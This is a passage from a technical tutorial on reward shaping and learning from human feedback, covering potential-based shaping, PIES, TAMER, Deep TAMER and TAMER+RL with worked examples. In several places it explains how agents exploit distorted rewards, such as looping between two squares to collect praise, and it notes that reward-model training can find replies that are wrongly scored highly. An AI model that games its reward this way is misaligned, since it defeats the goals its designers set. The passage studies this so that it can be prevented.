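Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the true value of each state. In the corridor of five squares, these values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for squares 1 to 4, and 0 for the dock. Every move to the right then has a total reward of 0, including the last one, where the dock's 10 cancels the −10 from shaping. A move left from square 3 gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. If all Q-values start at zero, a single wrong move in a square makes the robot prefer "right" there, even if it has never reached the dock. With the task reward alone, the robot needed four runs before the value of its first step changed.

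Anyone who knew those numbers would already have solved the task, so a designer has to estimate them. For a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and every step gave a reward of -1, Ng and his co-authors used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward expected on the way there.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning with a fixed potential makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start at that potential. If both choose actions by comparing Q-values, they behave identically. This gives another way to understand the guarantee, since the teacher's knowledge only sets initial estimates that the agent can correct through experience.

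That first guess can be bad. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem covers the set of best policies, not the speed of learning. A bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful parts of the environment. If a teacher scored the corridor backwards, "right" would still be the best policy, but the robot could take much longer to find it.

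### Feedback that is right on average

Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, who built the voice-trained robot, defend their method with a less strict argument. They claim that a robot will still learn the right policy if the teacher's feedback is correct on average. They argue for two versions of this condition but do not prove either.

The looser version requires only that most of the rewards agree with the goal. The loop between A and B is a counterexample, because everything the teacher says there is correct and the robot still never reaches a goal ten or more steps away. The loop's value depends on how the rewards add up around it, while agreement with the goal concerns only the sign of each reward.

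Speech recognition errors don't change this conclusion. The 20% error rate from the earlier example cuts the average "good" to 6 and the value of the loop to 31.6, which is still more than the reward of a goal 12 or more steps away. The errors weaken both the distortion and the useful signal.

The stricter version requires the *expected* added reward for each move to follow a potential, and it is sound under the right conditions. Q-learning averages the rewards it receives, so in the long run its values depend on the average reward for each move. If those averages follow a potential, the theorem applies to them. Suppose the program gives +10 for going to B and −11.1 for returning, and a fifth of all signals arrive with the wrong sign. The errors shrink both averages in the same proportion, to +6 and −6.7, so the loop is still worth nothing.

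However, the averages must stay fixed and the learning rate must shrink towards zero. With a constant rate, each error keeps changing the Q-values. A live teacher is also unlikely to meet the condition by instinct. They would have to scold each retreat slightly harder than they praised the advance, by a margin that depends on the discount factor, and withdraw the remaining praise at the goal.

### After the teacher stops

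The robot may still recover from a distorted reward once the teacher stops giving feedback. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, list the standard conditions under which Q-learning finds the correct values. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards must be bounded, and exploration and the learning rate must fall gradually to zero. The starting values don't matter, so once the feedback stops, the distorted Q-values are only a poor starting point for learning the original task.

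When the teacher stops giving feedback in the loop, the robot's learned values are 52.6 for moving from A to B and 47.4 for moving back. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first lap without feedback lowers them to 47.6 and 45.1, and they then fall by about 6% a lap. If the goal is nine steps beyond B and the robot has already learned a value of 43.0 for continuing towards it, the robot leaves the loop after two laps without feedback.

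If the robot has never gone beyond B, the outcome depends on exploration. Its value for going on is still 0, and the value of the loop shrinks but never reaches 0, so a robot that always takes the highest-valued action will circle forever. It needs enough random moves to find the goal, nine steps away. A small penalty for each step also helps, because it eventually pushes the loop's value below 0, and the robot then tries going on instead.

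This may be why the voice-trained robots ended up with much the same policies as robots without a teacher. The distortion still matters, because the time the robot spends unlearning it reduces the time the teacher saved. Distortion could also continue if something else takes over the teacher's job. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate their teachers, for example, kept adding ratings after the people had left.

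### Scoring actions and changing the scores

A potential over states does not fit human feedback well, because teachers mostly judge actions and often change their minds. Two extensions address these problems.

Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state in 2003. The added reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. A learned model of the teacher's reward can supply this kind of potential, which is one way to combine TAMER with a task reward. The extension has a trap, which Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, illustrate. An expert who wants to encourage an action gives it a score of 1 and everything else 0. Without discounting, the added reward for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent receives a penalty for following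 the advice.

Shaping now lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Without this step, the advice would steer the agent away from the advised action. At the start all Q-values are 0, so the agent picks the advised action, which has a Φ of 1 while the others have 0. As learning continues, the −1 in the reward cancels the +1 added at the choice, and the agent chooses by the actions' real values alone.

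Devlin and Kudenko dealt with scores that change during learning. Their added reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. Suppose the teacher's score for a square is 5 when the robot arrives, and the teacher raises it to 8 while the robot is there. With γ = 0.9, the robot received 0.9 × 5 for arriving, so the program must subtract 5 when the robot leaves. If it subtracted 8, the two terms would no longer cancel. The new score applies from the next visit.

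With this rule, the sum of the added rewards along a path still depends only on the potential of the first state, and the potentials never have to converge. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with potentials that changed at random throughout learning. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one cannot be replaced by a set of starting Q-values, so a teacher can keep influencing where the agent explores.

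Bahrpeyma reads the guarantee more narrowly than the formula might suggest. The guarantee applies directly if the scores change on a schedule. If the scores depend on the agent's current policy, the best policies are guaranteed to stay the same only in a much larger problem whose state includes that policy. The same result does not follow for the original task. Teachers who raise their standards as the robot improves seem to fall into this second case.

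### Converting praise into a potential

Both extensions still ask the teacher for scores, while most people would rather say "good" or "bad" and have the program do the rest. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to build that program. It takes any advice reward, R†, such as +10 for moving from A to B, and learns a potential from it:

1. Keep a second table of values, Φ(s, a), next to the Q-values, and start it at 0.
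2. After each move, update Φ with the ordinary learning rule, but use −R† as the reward.
3. Add γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the task reward, using the newly updated Φ for the first term and the old one for the second.
4. Update the Q-values with the sum.

The minus sign in the second step makes the conversion work. Once the table has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −R† plus the average of γΦ(s′, a′), the discounted next value. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R† on average, so the agent receives the reward the teacher meant to give, in potential-based form. The second table has to learn faster than the Q-values for this to hold.

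The team tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem. An agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave +1 for every move right or down. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that alternates between right and left forever collects about 50 from the advice, while one that takes the direct route collects a little over 30 before the goal ends the episode. When the team added the advice directly to the task reward, the agent's performance got worse over 100 episodes as it found such cycles. With the conversion, the agent learned much faster than one without advice. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

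In the second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart and was praised for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. The conversion again worked best, and the agent using it balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. Raw advice did less harm than in the grid, perhaps because an agent can keep collecting this praise only while the pole stays up.

### The flaw, and PIES

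Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the conversion can change the best policy after all. Good advice still sped up learning, as in the original tests, but bad advice could leave the agent with the wrong policy.

The loop between A and B shows how this can happen. If the robot keeps circling, the second table settles at −52.6 for moving to B and −47.4 for moving back. The added reward is then 0.9 × (−47.4) + 52.6 = 10 for moving to B and 0 for moving back. These match the teacher's original rewards, so the loop is worth 52.6 again. The penalties that should offset the praise occurred only early on, while the table was falling from 0, and a robot that keeps learning replaces those early experiences with newer ones.

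The error is that Harutyunyan and colleagues had the agent add back the *initial* potential when choosing an action. That potential was 0, so adding it changed nothing. Devlin and Kudenko's result implies that the Q-values are too low by the *current* potential. Adding that back gives 52.6 − 52.6 = 0, which removes the agent's incentive to loop but also cancels everything the advice contributed. Behboudian and colleagues tested a corrected version and found that good advice no longer sped up learning.

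Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns separate values from the advice. When it chooses an action, it multiplies the advice values by a weight and adds them to the Q-values. The weight falls to zero during training, so advice of any form can guide early choices, but final choices depend only on the Q-values.

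Bad advice can still waste time before then. If the goal is nine steps beyond B, going on is worth 43.0 by the task reward and turning back is worth 34.9. At full weight, the advice adds 47.4 to turning back, so for a robot already circling, the loop is worth more until the weight drops below about 0.17. Someone has to choose how fast the weight falls, and the right speed depends on how good the teacher is. Bahrpeyma therefore classes the guarantee as recovering the best policy in the long run, which is weaker than preserving it throughout.

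Forbes and colleagues proposed another method in 2024, in which the program subtracts every added reward before the episode ends, increasing the amount to make up for discounting. If it cancels the +10 for praise one step later, it subtracts 11.1, the same penalty as before. If it waits ten steps, it subtracts 28.7. The best policies stay the same as long as the program cancels every added reward this way and no reward depends on later actions. Forbes and colleagues designed the method for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, and tested it in small grids. It looks well suited to a teacher's praise, because the teacher would not have to score anything.

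### What survives in deep learning systems

All the worked examples above use tables with one entry for each action in each state. Deep learning systems estimate values with neural networks, and they usually learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the agent samples repeatedly. The theorem still holds, so the task has the same best policies with and without the shaping, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will find one of them. Bahrpeyma notes that a changing added reward gives the network a moving target, and that the theorem does not cover how this affects learning.

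Replay also makes it easy to break the cancellation by accident. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a stored move between states with scores of 4 and 5 has an added reward of 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5. If the scores later rise to 6 and 8, recomputing the reward with both new scores gives 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2, which is valid for the current potential. If the program updates only the second score, it gets 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, and the terms along the path no longer cancel. Even when both scores are updated, the agent is solving a series of slightly different problems, and Bahrpeyma treats the effect on learning as an open question. If the replay buffer stores raw praise, the agent can keep learning from a "good" long after the teacher has stopped, which delays the recovery described above.

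According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, the guarantee also holds for agents that use one network to act and another to estimate values, if the value network's training experience and training targets use the same shaped reward. The paper's software therefore adds the shaping before the reward reaches the learning algorithm. The pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it does not show whether the added reward speeds up learning.

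*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a network to produce the potential and keeps improving it throughout training with the help of a model that interprets images. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to do this safely. The potential of every final state must still be zero, and the program has to set this because the network will not learn it by itself.

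Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can affect learning even though it doesn't change which policies are best. Adding 10, for example, shifts every policy's total reward by the same −10. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such shifts measurably improved learning in deep networks. One likely reason is that a network's estimates start near zero, so a shift affects whether untried actions look better or worse than familiar ones.

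Many recent systems give up the guarantee. *Reward-Zero* (2026) notes that many modern exploration bonuses change over time or depend on learned features, which can violate the theorem's assumptions and bias the policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says the same of its own rewards, which a language model writes. It also distinguishes two kinds of bonus that a teacher might give. A bonus for each step can make longer runs earn more reward than finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone rules out loops like the bicycle's, though it can still make the agent prefer a different route.

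## Training from a model of the teacher's reward: TAMER

The robot in the previous section circled between squares A and B because its learning rule added up all the praise it expected in future. In square B, a TAMER agent compares the human reward it predicts for going on with the human reward it predicts for turning back, without adding any praise it might get later. If both predictions are still 0, a single "bad" for turning back is enough to make it go on.

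Knox and Stone argued in *TAMER* (2008) that the agent can rely on the teacher to consider the long-term effects of its actions. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives checkers as an example. The task reward may be 0 until the game ends, but a good player can object at once to a move that will lead to trouble later, even if it loses no pieces now.

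### Predicting the teacher's reward

TAMER assumes that the teacher's signals come from a function H(s, a), which specifies the reward the teacher would give for any action in any state. Knox and Stone (2014) call this function hypothetical in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. The agent's model of human reward, Ĥ(s, a), approximates it.

The model of the teacher's reward can be inaccurate and still produce the right policy, because only the order of the actions within each state matters. If the teacher would give +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", a model that predicts 0.1 and −0.05 leads to the same action. This suits an agent that learns from few signals in small steps, since its predictions may never get close to the teacher's actual rewards.

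The model has to score actions, not just states. When Knox and colleagues tried predicting the teacher's reward from the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing. To teach a policy that way, a teacher would have to rank a huge number of states correctly. When the model scores actions, the teacher only has to make the best action in each state score highest.

The learning rule is SARSA with the discount factor set to 0 and the teacher's signal, h, in place of the task reward:

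Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

Knox and Stone explain how to convert a working Sarsa(λ) program to TAMER on the website for their 2009 paper. Besides the two changes above, the programmer removes the eligibility traces and the random actions, skips the update when h is 0, and considers lowering the learning rate to 0.01 or less.

TAMER gives no weight to future reward, and other systems that learn from human reward tend to give it little. Knox and Stone found discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 in five of six earlier projects, including 0.9 for the voice-trained robots. When a programmer writes the reward function, the factor is rarely below 0.9. At 0.75, which Thomaz and Breazeal used, a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 6% of its value, compared with 90% at 0.99.

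### The algorithm, line by line

The basic version, for tasks slow enough that the teacher can judge one action at a time, runs as follows:

1. Start with a model that predicts 0 for every action in every state.
2. At each time step, add up the signals the teacher has sent since the last step. The total is h.
3. If h is not 0, subtract the model's prediction for the last action from h to get the error, and use the error to update the model.
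4. If h is 0, leave the model as it is.
5. Observe the current state, predict the human reward for every available action, and choose the action with the highest prediction. Break ties at random.
6. Store the description of this state and action, take the action, wait for the next time step and go back to step 2.

Suppose the corridor robot is in square 3 with both predictions at 0 and happens to choose "left". The teacher sends −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, Ĥ(3, left) falls to −0.5, so the robot goes right the next time it is in square 3. Two signals of +1 on later visits raise Ĥ(3, right) to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

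Step 4 keeps silence from erasing what the robot has learned. A silent teacher may be distracted, or may have stopped giving feedback because the robot now does what they want. If the program treated silence as a label of 0, five silent visits would cut the 0.75 to 0.02, and the robot would lose its training just when the teacher was satisfied with it. The drawback is that the robot learns nothing when a teacher withholds praise to show disapproval.

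Step 5 contains no deliberate exploration, although the usual advice in reinforcement learning is to try random actions now and then. Knox and Stone found that their agents did not need it, because the teacher can drive exploration. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for an unwanted action, and once it drops below the prediction for another action, the agent tries that one instead. This works only if the teacher recognises that the action is unwanted. If the teacher praises a merely adequate first attempt, the agent may never try a better action that the teacher doesn't know about. Knox and Stone recommend adding some exploration in such cases.

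In the computer game Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall into a grid, and every completely filled row disappears. On a board of 10 by 20 cells, the game has more than 2²⁰⁰ states, too many for the kind of prediction table that is enough for a corridor of five squares. The agent therefore describes each placement by a short list of numbers, called *features*, and predicts the human reward by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The features measure how the placement changes the board, including the heights of the columns and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them.

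Suppose a placement adds one hole and raises the tallest column by two cells, and the teacher sends −1. All weights are 0, so the prediction is 0 and the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for holes changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1 and the weight for height by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent now predicts −0.3 for a placement that adds three holes without raising the tallest column, even on a board it has never seen. The update also makes each added cell of height count twice as much as each added hole, which the teacher may not have intended. Further signals about other placements can correct this.

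### Which action was the signal about?

In Tetris, the teacher has time to judge each placement while the next piece falls. In Mountain Car, another standard test, a car sits between two steep hills and has to drive back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. But the agent chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more by the time the teacher has pressed a key.

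Knox and Stone assume that each signal is about a single action and give each recent action a *credit* equal to the probability that it was the one. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. An action's credit is then the amount of time it spent inside that range, divided by the 0.4 seconds that the range covers. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

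| Step | When it happened (seconds before the signal) | Time inside the range | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The credits always add up to 1. If the signal arrives 0.05 seconds into a step, the range reaches back to a fifth step, and the credits from the latest step to the earliest are 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

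The update multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds up the results, and uses the total as the features of a single action. Suppose the model has two weights for the part of the track where the car is, one for accelerating left and one for accelerating right, and both are 0. The car's last four actions, in order, were left, right, right and left, and the teacher sends +1. The credits for "left" add up to 0.375 + 0 = 0.375, and those for "right" to 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. The model predicts 0, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for "left" rises to 0.0375 and the weight for "right" to 0.0625, so the model now predicts more reward for accelerating right.

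If the program had applied the whole signal to the latest action, "left" would have risen to 0.1 and "right" would have stayed at 0, so the program would have learned the wrong lesson. Eligibility traces, which Knox and Stone had suggested for fast tasks in 2008, would also have given the latest action the largest share. The credit calculation gives that action no credit, because nobody can react to it in under 0.2 seconds.

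The teacher may not have been praising the earlier "left" either, even though it received a weight of 0.0375. If the next praise follows four steps to the right, the error is 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, and the weight for "right" rises to 0.156 while the weight for "left" doesn't change. Over many signals, the actions the teacher meant to praise gain more weight than those that only happened around the same time.

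The calculation works with any assumed distribution of delays. Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. They based its shape on William Hockley's 1984 measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button. They also suggested measuring each teacher's reaction time before training.

### Tetris: fast learning with a low ceiling

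Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. They used one key for approval and another for disapproval, and could press a key several times to strengthen the signal. Nobody told them how the agent learned or which features it used.

By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a teacher:

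| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are policy search methods, which test many complete policies and build new ones from those that score best. Neither improved in its first 500 games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents. In Knox and Stone's tests, Sarsa(λ) never exceeded about 30 lines per game, even after hundreds of games. One version of the relational method came closer to TAMER's learning speed, clearing about 42 lines in its third game, but it could no longer do this by its fifth, and its developers rejected it.

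Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The best single game, with 809 lines, came after that point, and Knox and Stone attributed the variation in later scores to chance. They suspected that the constant learning rate held the agents back. The features were probably not the cause, since some of the policy search methods used the same kind of linear model, but Knox and Stone also suggested that a weighted sum of these features might describe an excellent policy but not a teacher's reward.

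The count of three games excludes the time teachers spent learning to train the agent. Each teacher practised for two runs, and only the third went into the data. The written instructions estimated about ten minutes for practice and 15 for the real session, but teachers could practise for as long as they liked. The agent started from scratch in the recorded run, so the result shows how quickly TAMER learns from a teacher who has had some practice. A first-time teacher should expect to spend longer.

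### Mountain Car: an early lead that depends on the teacher

Nineteen people each trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car for three runs of 20 episodes. The task reward was −1 per time step. The TAMER agents never received it, but Knox and Stone used it to score the results. For comparison, they trained two Sarsa(λ) agents, one tuned for the highest total reward over the first three episodes and the other over all 20.

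Throughout the run, the TAMER agents did better on average than the agent tuned for three episodes. They also beat the agent tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. The TAMER agents earned more total reward over all 20 episodes than either tuned agent. The four teachers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

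The teachers' results varied widely. Agents with the five best teachers consistently beat both Sarsa(λ) agents, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, so part of the gap is probably luck. Even so, someone with a well-tuned learning program and a simulator that is easy to run might gain nothing from adding an average teacher on a task like this one.

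The comparison leaves out preparation on both sides. Knox and Stone dropped each teacher's first run as practice, and AI students and postdocs were instructed to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. Tuning the Sarsa(λ) agents took at least fifty rounds of adjusting one setting at a time, and the 20 episodes don't include any of those trials. On a real car, where every trial costs money, the tuning would be the larger omission.

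### Five behaviours on one robot

TAMER's other advantage is that the teacher can choose the task. Tetris and Mountain Car can't show this because both already have a score. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal tested it on Nexi, a wheeled robot. Knox trained the robot to respond in five different ways to an object he could move around the room. He used the same program each time and changed only his feedback and how he moved the object.

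| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach and stop just before it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front of it, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
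| Magnetic control | Move away from the object when it is behind the robot, otherwise stay still | 7.3 |

Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The program described each situation by the distance and angle to the object, and Knox sent +1 or −1 with a presentation remote. To predict the human reward for an action, the program averaged the labels from the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action. It also shrank each label towards 0 the more its situation differed from the current one. With both features scaled from 0 to 1, a −1 from a situation at a distance of 1 from the current one counted as −0.5. Without this, one or two early −1 labels could have made Nexi avoid an action in every situation.

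Nearly all the failed sessions happened because Knox and the robot had different information. The cameras that tracked the object sometimes lost it, and the program kept using its last known position. Knox judged Nexi's actions by where the object really was, so his feedback didn't match the position the program was using. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object fixed this. Nexi also started moving a moment after the program chose a new action, so feedback could be credited to the wrong action. The team made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the teacher time to see it.

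After the alarm was added, Knox taught the last four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. By then he also had another half day of practice and a teaching strategy that seemed to work better, so the alarm was not the only reason for the shorter times. The study shows that TAMER can teach a real robot several behaviours. Because its only teacher had helped invent the method, it doesn't show how often an ordinary owner would succeed.

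Knox and colleagues also point out that because TAMER does not look ahead, the teacher must show which action is right in each situation, such as turning left at a particular corner. A method that looked ahead could learn from a signal that only marked the goal, which would be less work for the teacher.

### Deep TAMER

In all these experiments, a designer had chosen a few useful features in advance. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced these features with a neural network that learns from the screen image. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where two successive images contain 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of feedback is far too little to train a large network from scratch, so they changed the procedure in three ways.

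Before the teacher gave any feedback, the program used screens from random play to train part of the network to compress the images to 100 numbers and reconstruct them. This part then stayed fixed, and the teacher's feedback trained only a small network on top of it.

Deep TAMER also stores every signal and reuses it, whereas the original TAMER learns from each signal once. Deep TAMER updates its model whenever a signal arrives, and every ten time steps it updates again from a sample of stored signals. Teachers sent a signal about every 25 steps, so every 100 steps included roughly four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones.

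Finally, Warnell and colleagues changed what the model has to fit. In the original version, the credit-weighted total of the predictions should match the signal. In Deep TAMER, the prediction for each recent action should match the signal on its own, and an action's weight determines how much its error matters:

loss = w × [ Ĥ(s, a) − h ]²

The weight w is the probability that the signal was about that action. For Bowling, the team assumed a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps per second, this range covers 76 steps, and the program moves the predictions for all of them towards the same value.

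Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten unrecorded minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up scoring higher than the person who trained them. Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same game images, but those agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep learning agents, trained for the same 15 minutes using only the game's score, also learned nothing useful. Published agents of this kind had reached between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training.

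An agent can outplay its teacher because recognising a good throw is easier than making one. In Bowling, people tended to wait until the pins had fallen, so they were mostly reporting a result they had just seen and needed little of the foresight that TAMER's original argument relies on. Because of this wait, the agents did worse when Warnell and colleagues switched to the 2009 work's gamma distribution of feedback delays, which assumes people react within about a second, but the throw being judged had happened two to four seconds earlier. The team tested only Bowling.

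### Where Deep TAMER struggles

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, later tested Deep TAMER on navigation tasks in the game Minecraft. In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep TAMER learned to do this reliably within a few episodes, although it needed many feedback signals before its behaviour changed at all.

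Deep TAMER did worse in the other task, where the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The agent stopped often, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It could also get stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to overlapping credit. They had set the delay to between 0.2 and 2 seconds, and each action lasted about one second, so a signal about a left turn often also applied to the right turn next to it. Since Deep TAMER pulls both predictions towards the same label, the model has trouble distinguishing the two turns.

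The teachers in this study were two of its authors, who were comparing Deep TAMER with their own method and had informally tuned the settings of both. There were only five trials of the first task and three of the second. The results show that these failures can happen, but give little idea of how common they are. Their method treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, whereas TAMER is based on the assumption that the same action earns the same feedback however well the agent behaves, as MacGlashan and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

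The experiment by Zhang and colleagues had far more teachers, 50 in all. Their version of Deep TAMER could handle continuous actions because a second network learned to propose the action with the highest predicted feedback. It nearly matched the other methods in bowling but fell well behind in the two mazes. In both mazes, more people trained an agent to a given level by adding their ratings to the task reward than by using Deep TAMER, so a few bad teachers lowering the average does not fully explain the gap. Among the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores, the difference in success rate reached 50 percentage points.

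The two systems in that experiment differed in several ways, but the missing task reward probably explains at least part of the gap. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) notes that neither TAMER nor Deep TAMER can use rewards from the environment. An agent that finds the treasure by chance therefore learns nothing from it unless the teacher responds, while an agent that also has the task reward gets +10 every time. This weakness doesn't show in Bowling because the teacher sees the result of every throw within seconds and can report it.

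### Reward models that learn from comparisons

The reward models that developers now use to train language models also predict human approval, but they usually learn from comparisons instead of live ratings. Paul Christiano and colleagues combined this approach with deep learning in 2017, in work that Arumugam and colleagues describe as inspired by TAMER. People watch two short clips of an agent and choose the better one, and a network learns a reward that fits their choices, much as in Pref-GUIDE. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the long-run total of that reward, whereas a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest prediction. According to Warnell and colleagues, this extra learning takes around 10 million simulated steps, compared with a few thousand steps with a live teacher for Deep TAMER. For a language model, people typically compare two replies to the same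 prompt, and the reward model scores a whole reply. Like TAMER's Ĥ, this score is a complete judgement of one choice. But there are far too many possible replies to score them all and pick the best, so developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. This training can also find replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A TAMER teacher who sees the agent exploit such an error can correct it with the next key press, but an error in a finished reward model remains until someone collects new comparisons.

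## Combining a TAMER model with the task reward

In Tetris, TAMER agents reached their best level within three games. The best agents that learned from the game's own score started slowly but ended up clearing thousands of times as many lines. An agent that learned from both the teacher and the task reward might improve as quickly as the TAMER agents and still reach the higher final score. TAMER+RL refers to any method that uses a TAMER model to help an agent that also learns from the task reward.

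Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two signals have opposite weaknesses. Human reward is informative, because each "good" or "bad" reflects what the teacher expects an action to lead to. But it is flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often set low standards. The task reward is uninformative. In Mountain Car, it is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, whether or not the step helped. But it defines what counts as success, so it can't be wrong about that. TAMER+RL therefore uses the model of human reward only to guide the agent, and measures the agent's performance by the task reward.

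The argument applies only where someone has written a reward that captures the task. Knox had no such reward for the five behaviours he taught the robot Nexi, so he had nothing to combine with the TAMER model.

### Eight ways to use the model

Knox and Stone assumed that a teacher had already trained a TAMER agent and was no longer giving feedback. The saved model, Ĥ, stayed fixed, and its predictions guided a new Sarsa(λ) agent at every step as that agent learned from the task reward.

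They compared eight methods. In the table, c is a constant, w is a weight that shrinks by 2% after each episode, and "argmax" means the action with the highest value.

| Method | Formula | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added reward | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w Ĥ(s, a) | Learns from the task reward plus the predicted human reward |
| Extra feature | features′ = (features, Ĥ(s, a)) | Uses the prediction as one more input when estimating Q-values |
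| Initial Q-values | Q(s, a) ≈ c Ĥ(s, a) at the start | Begins with the predictions as its Q-values, then learns as usual |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c Ĥ(s, a) | Adds a permanent bonus to Q-values, both in choices and in updates |
| Extra action | A′ = A ∪ argmax Ĥ(s, a) | Gains one more option: do what the TAMER agent would do |
| Action biasing | a = argmax [Q(s, a) + w Ĥ(s, a)] | Adds a fading bonus to Q-values, but only when choosing an action |
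| Control sharing | a = argmax Ĥ(s, a) with probability p | Takes the TAMER agent's action some of the time and its own otherwise |
| Potential-based reward | R′ = R + c [φ(now) − φ(before)], where φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a) | Scores each state by its best prediction and learns from the change in score |

The first method resembles dynamic reward shaping, except that the extra reward comes from the model instead of a live teacher. In Bahrpeyma's terms, added reward and potential-based reward are adding methods, while action biasing and control sharing are guidance methods.

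Knox and Stone wanted the teacher's influence to fade with time or with repeated visits to a state, so that the task reward would determine the final policy. Q augmentation can achieve this even though its bonus is permanent. The update compares each reward with Q + cĤ, so an agent that stores Q in a table keeps adjusting it until the sum is correct and the bonus no longer affects the agent's choices.

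### Action biasing and control sharing in numbers

Suppose a Mountain Car agent has to choose between two actions with Q-values of −100 and −98. Left alone, it would take the second. The model predicts a human reward of 0.6 for the first action and −0.4 for the second, and the weight is 10. With action biasing, the agent compares

−100 + 10 × 0.6 = −94 with −98 + 10 × (−0.4) = −102

and takes the first action. It then updates the Q-value of that action from the task reward alone, so the teacher's opinion never enters its estimates.

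The predictions differ by 1, so the agent picks the teacher's favourite action as long as the weight is above 2, the gap between the Q-values. The weight shrinks by 2% after each episode and drops below 2 after 80 episodes. If the Q-values haven't changed by then, the agent goes back to the action with the higher Q-value. But it has had 80 episodes to try the teacher's favourite, and if that action is better, its Q-value should have risen.

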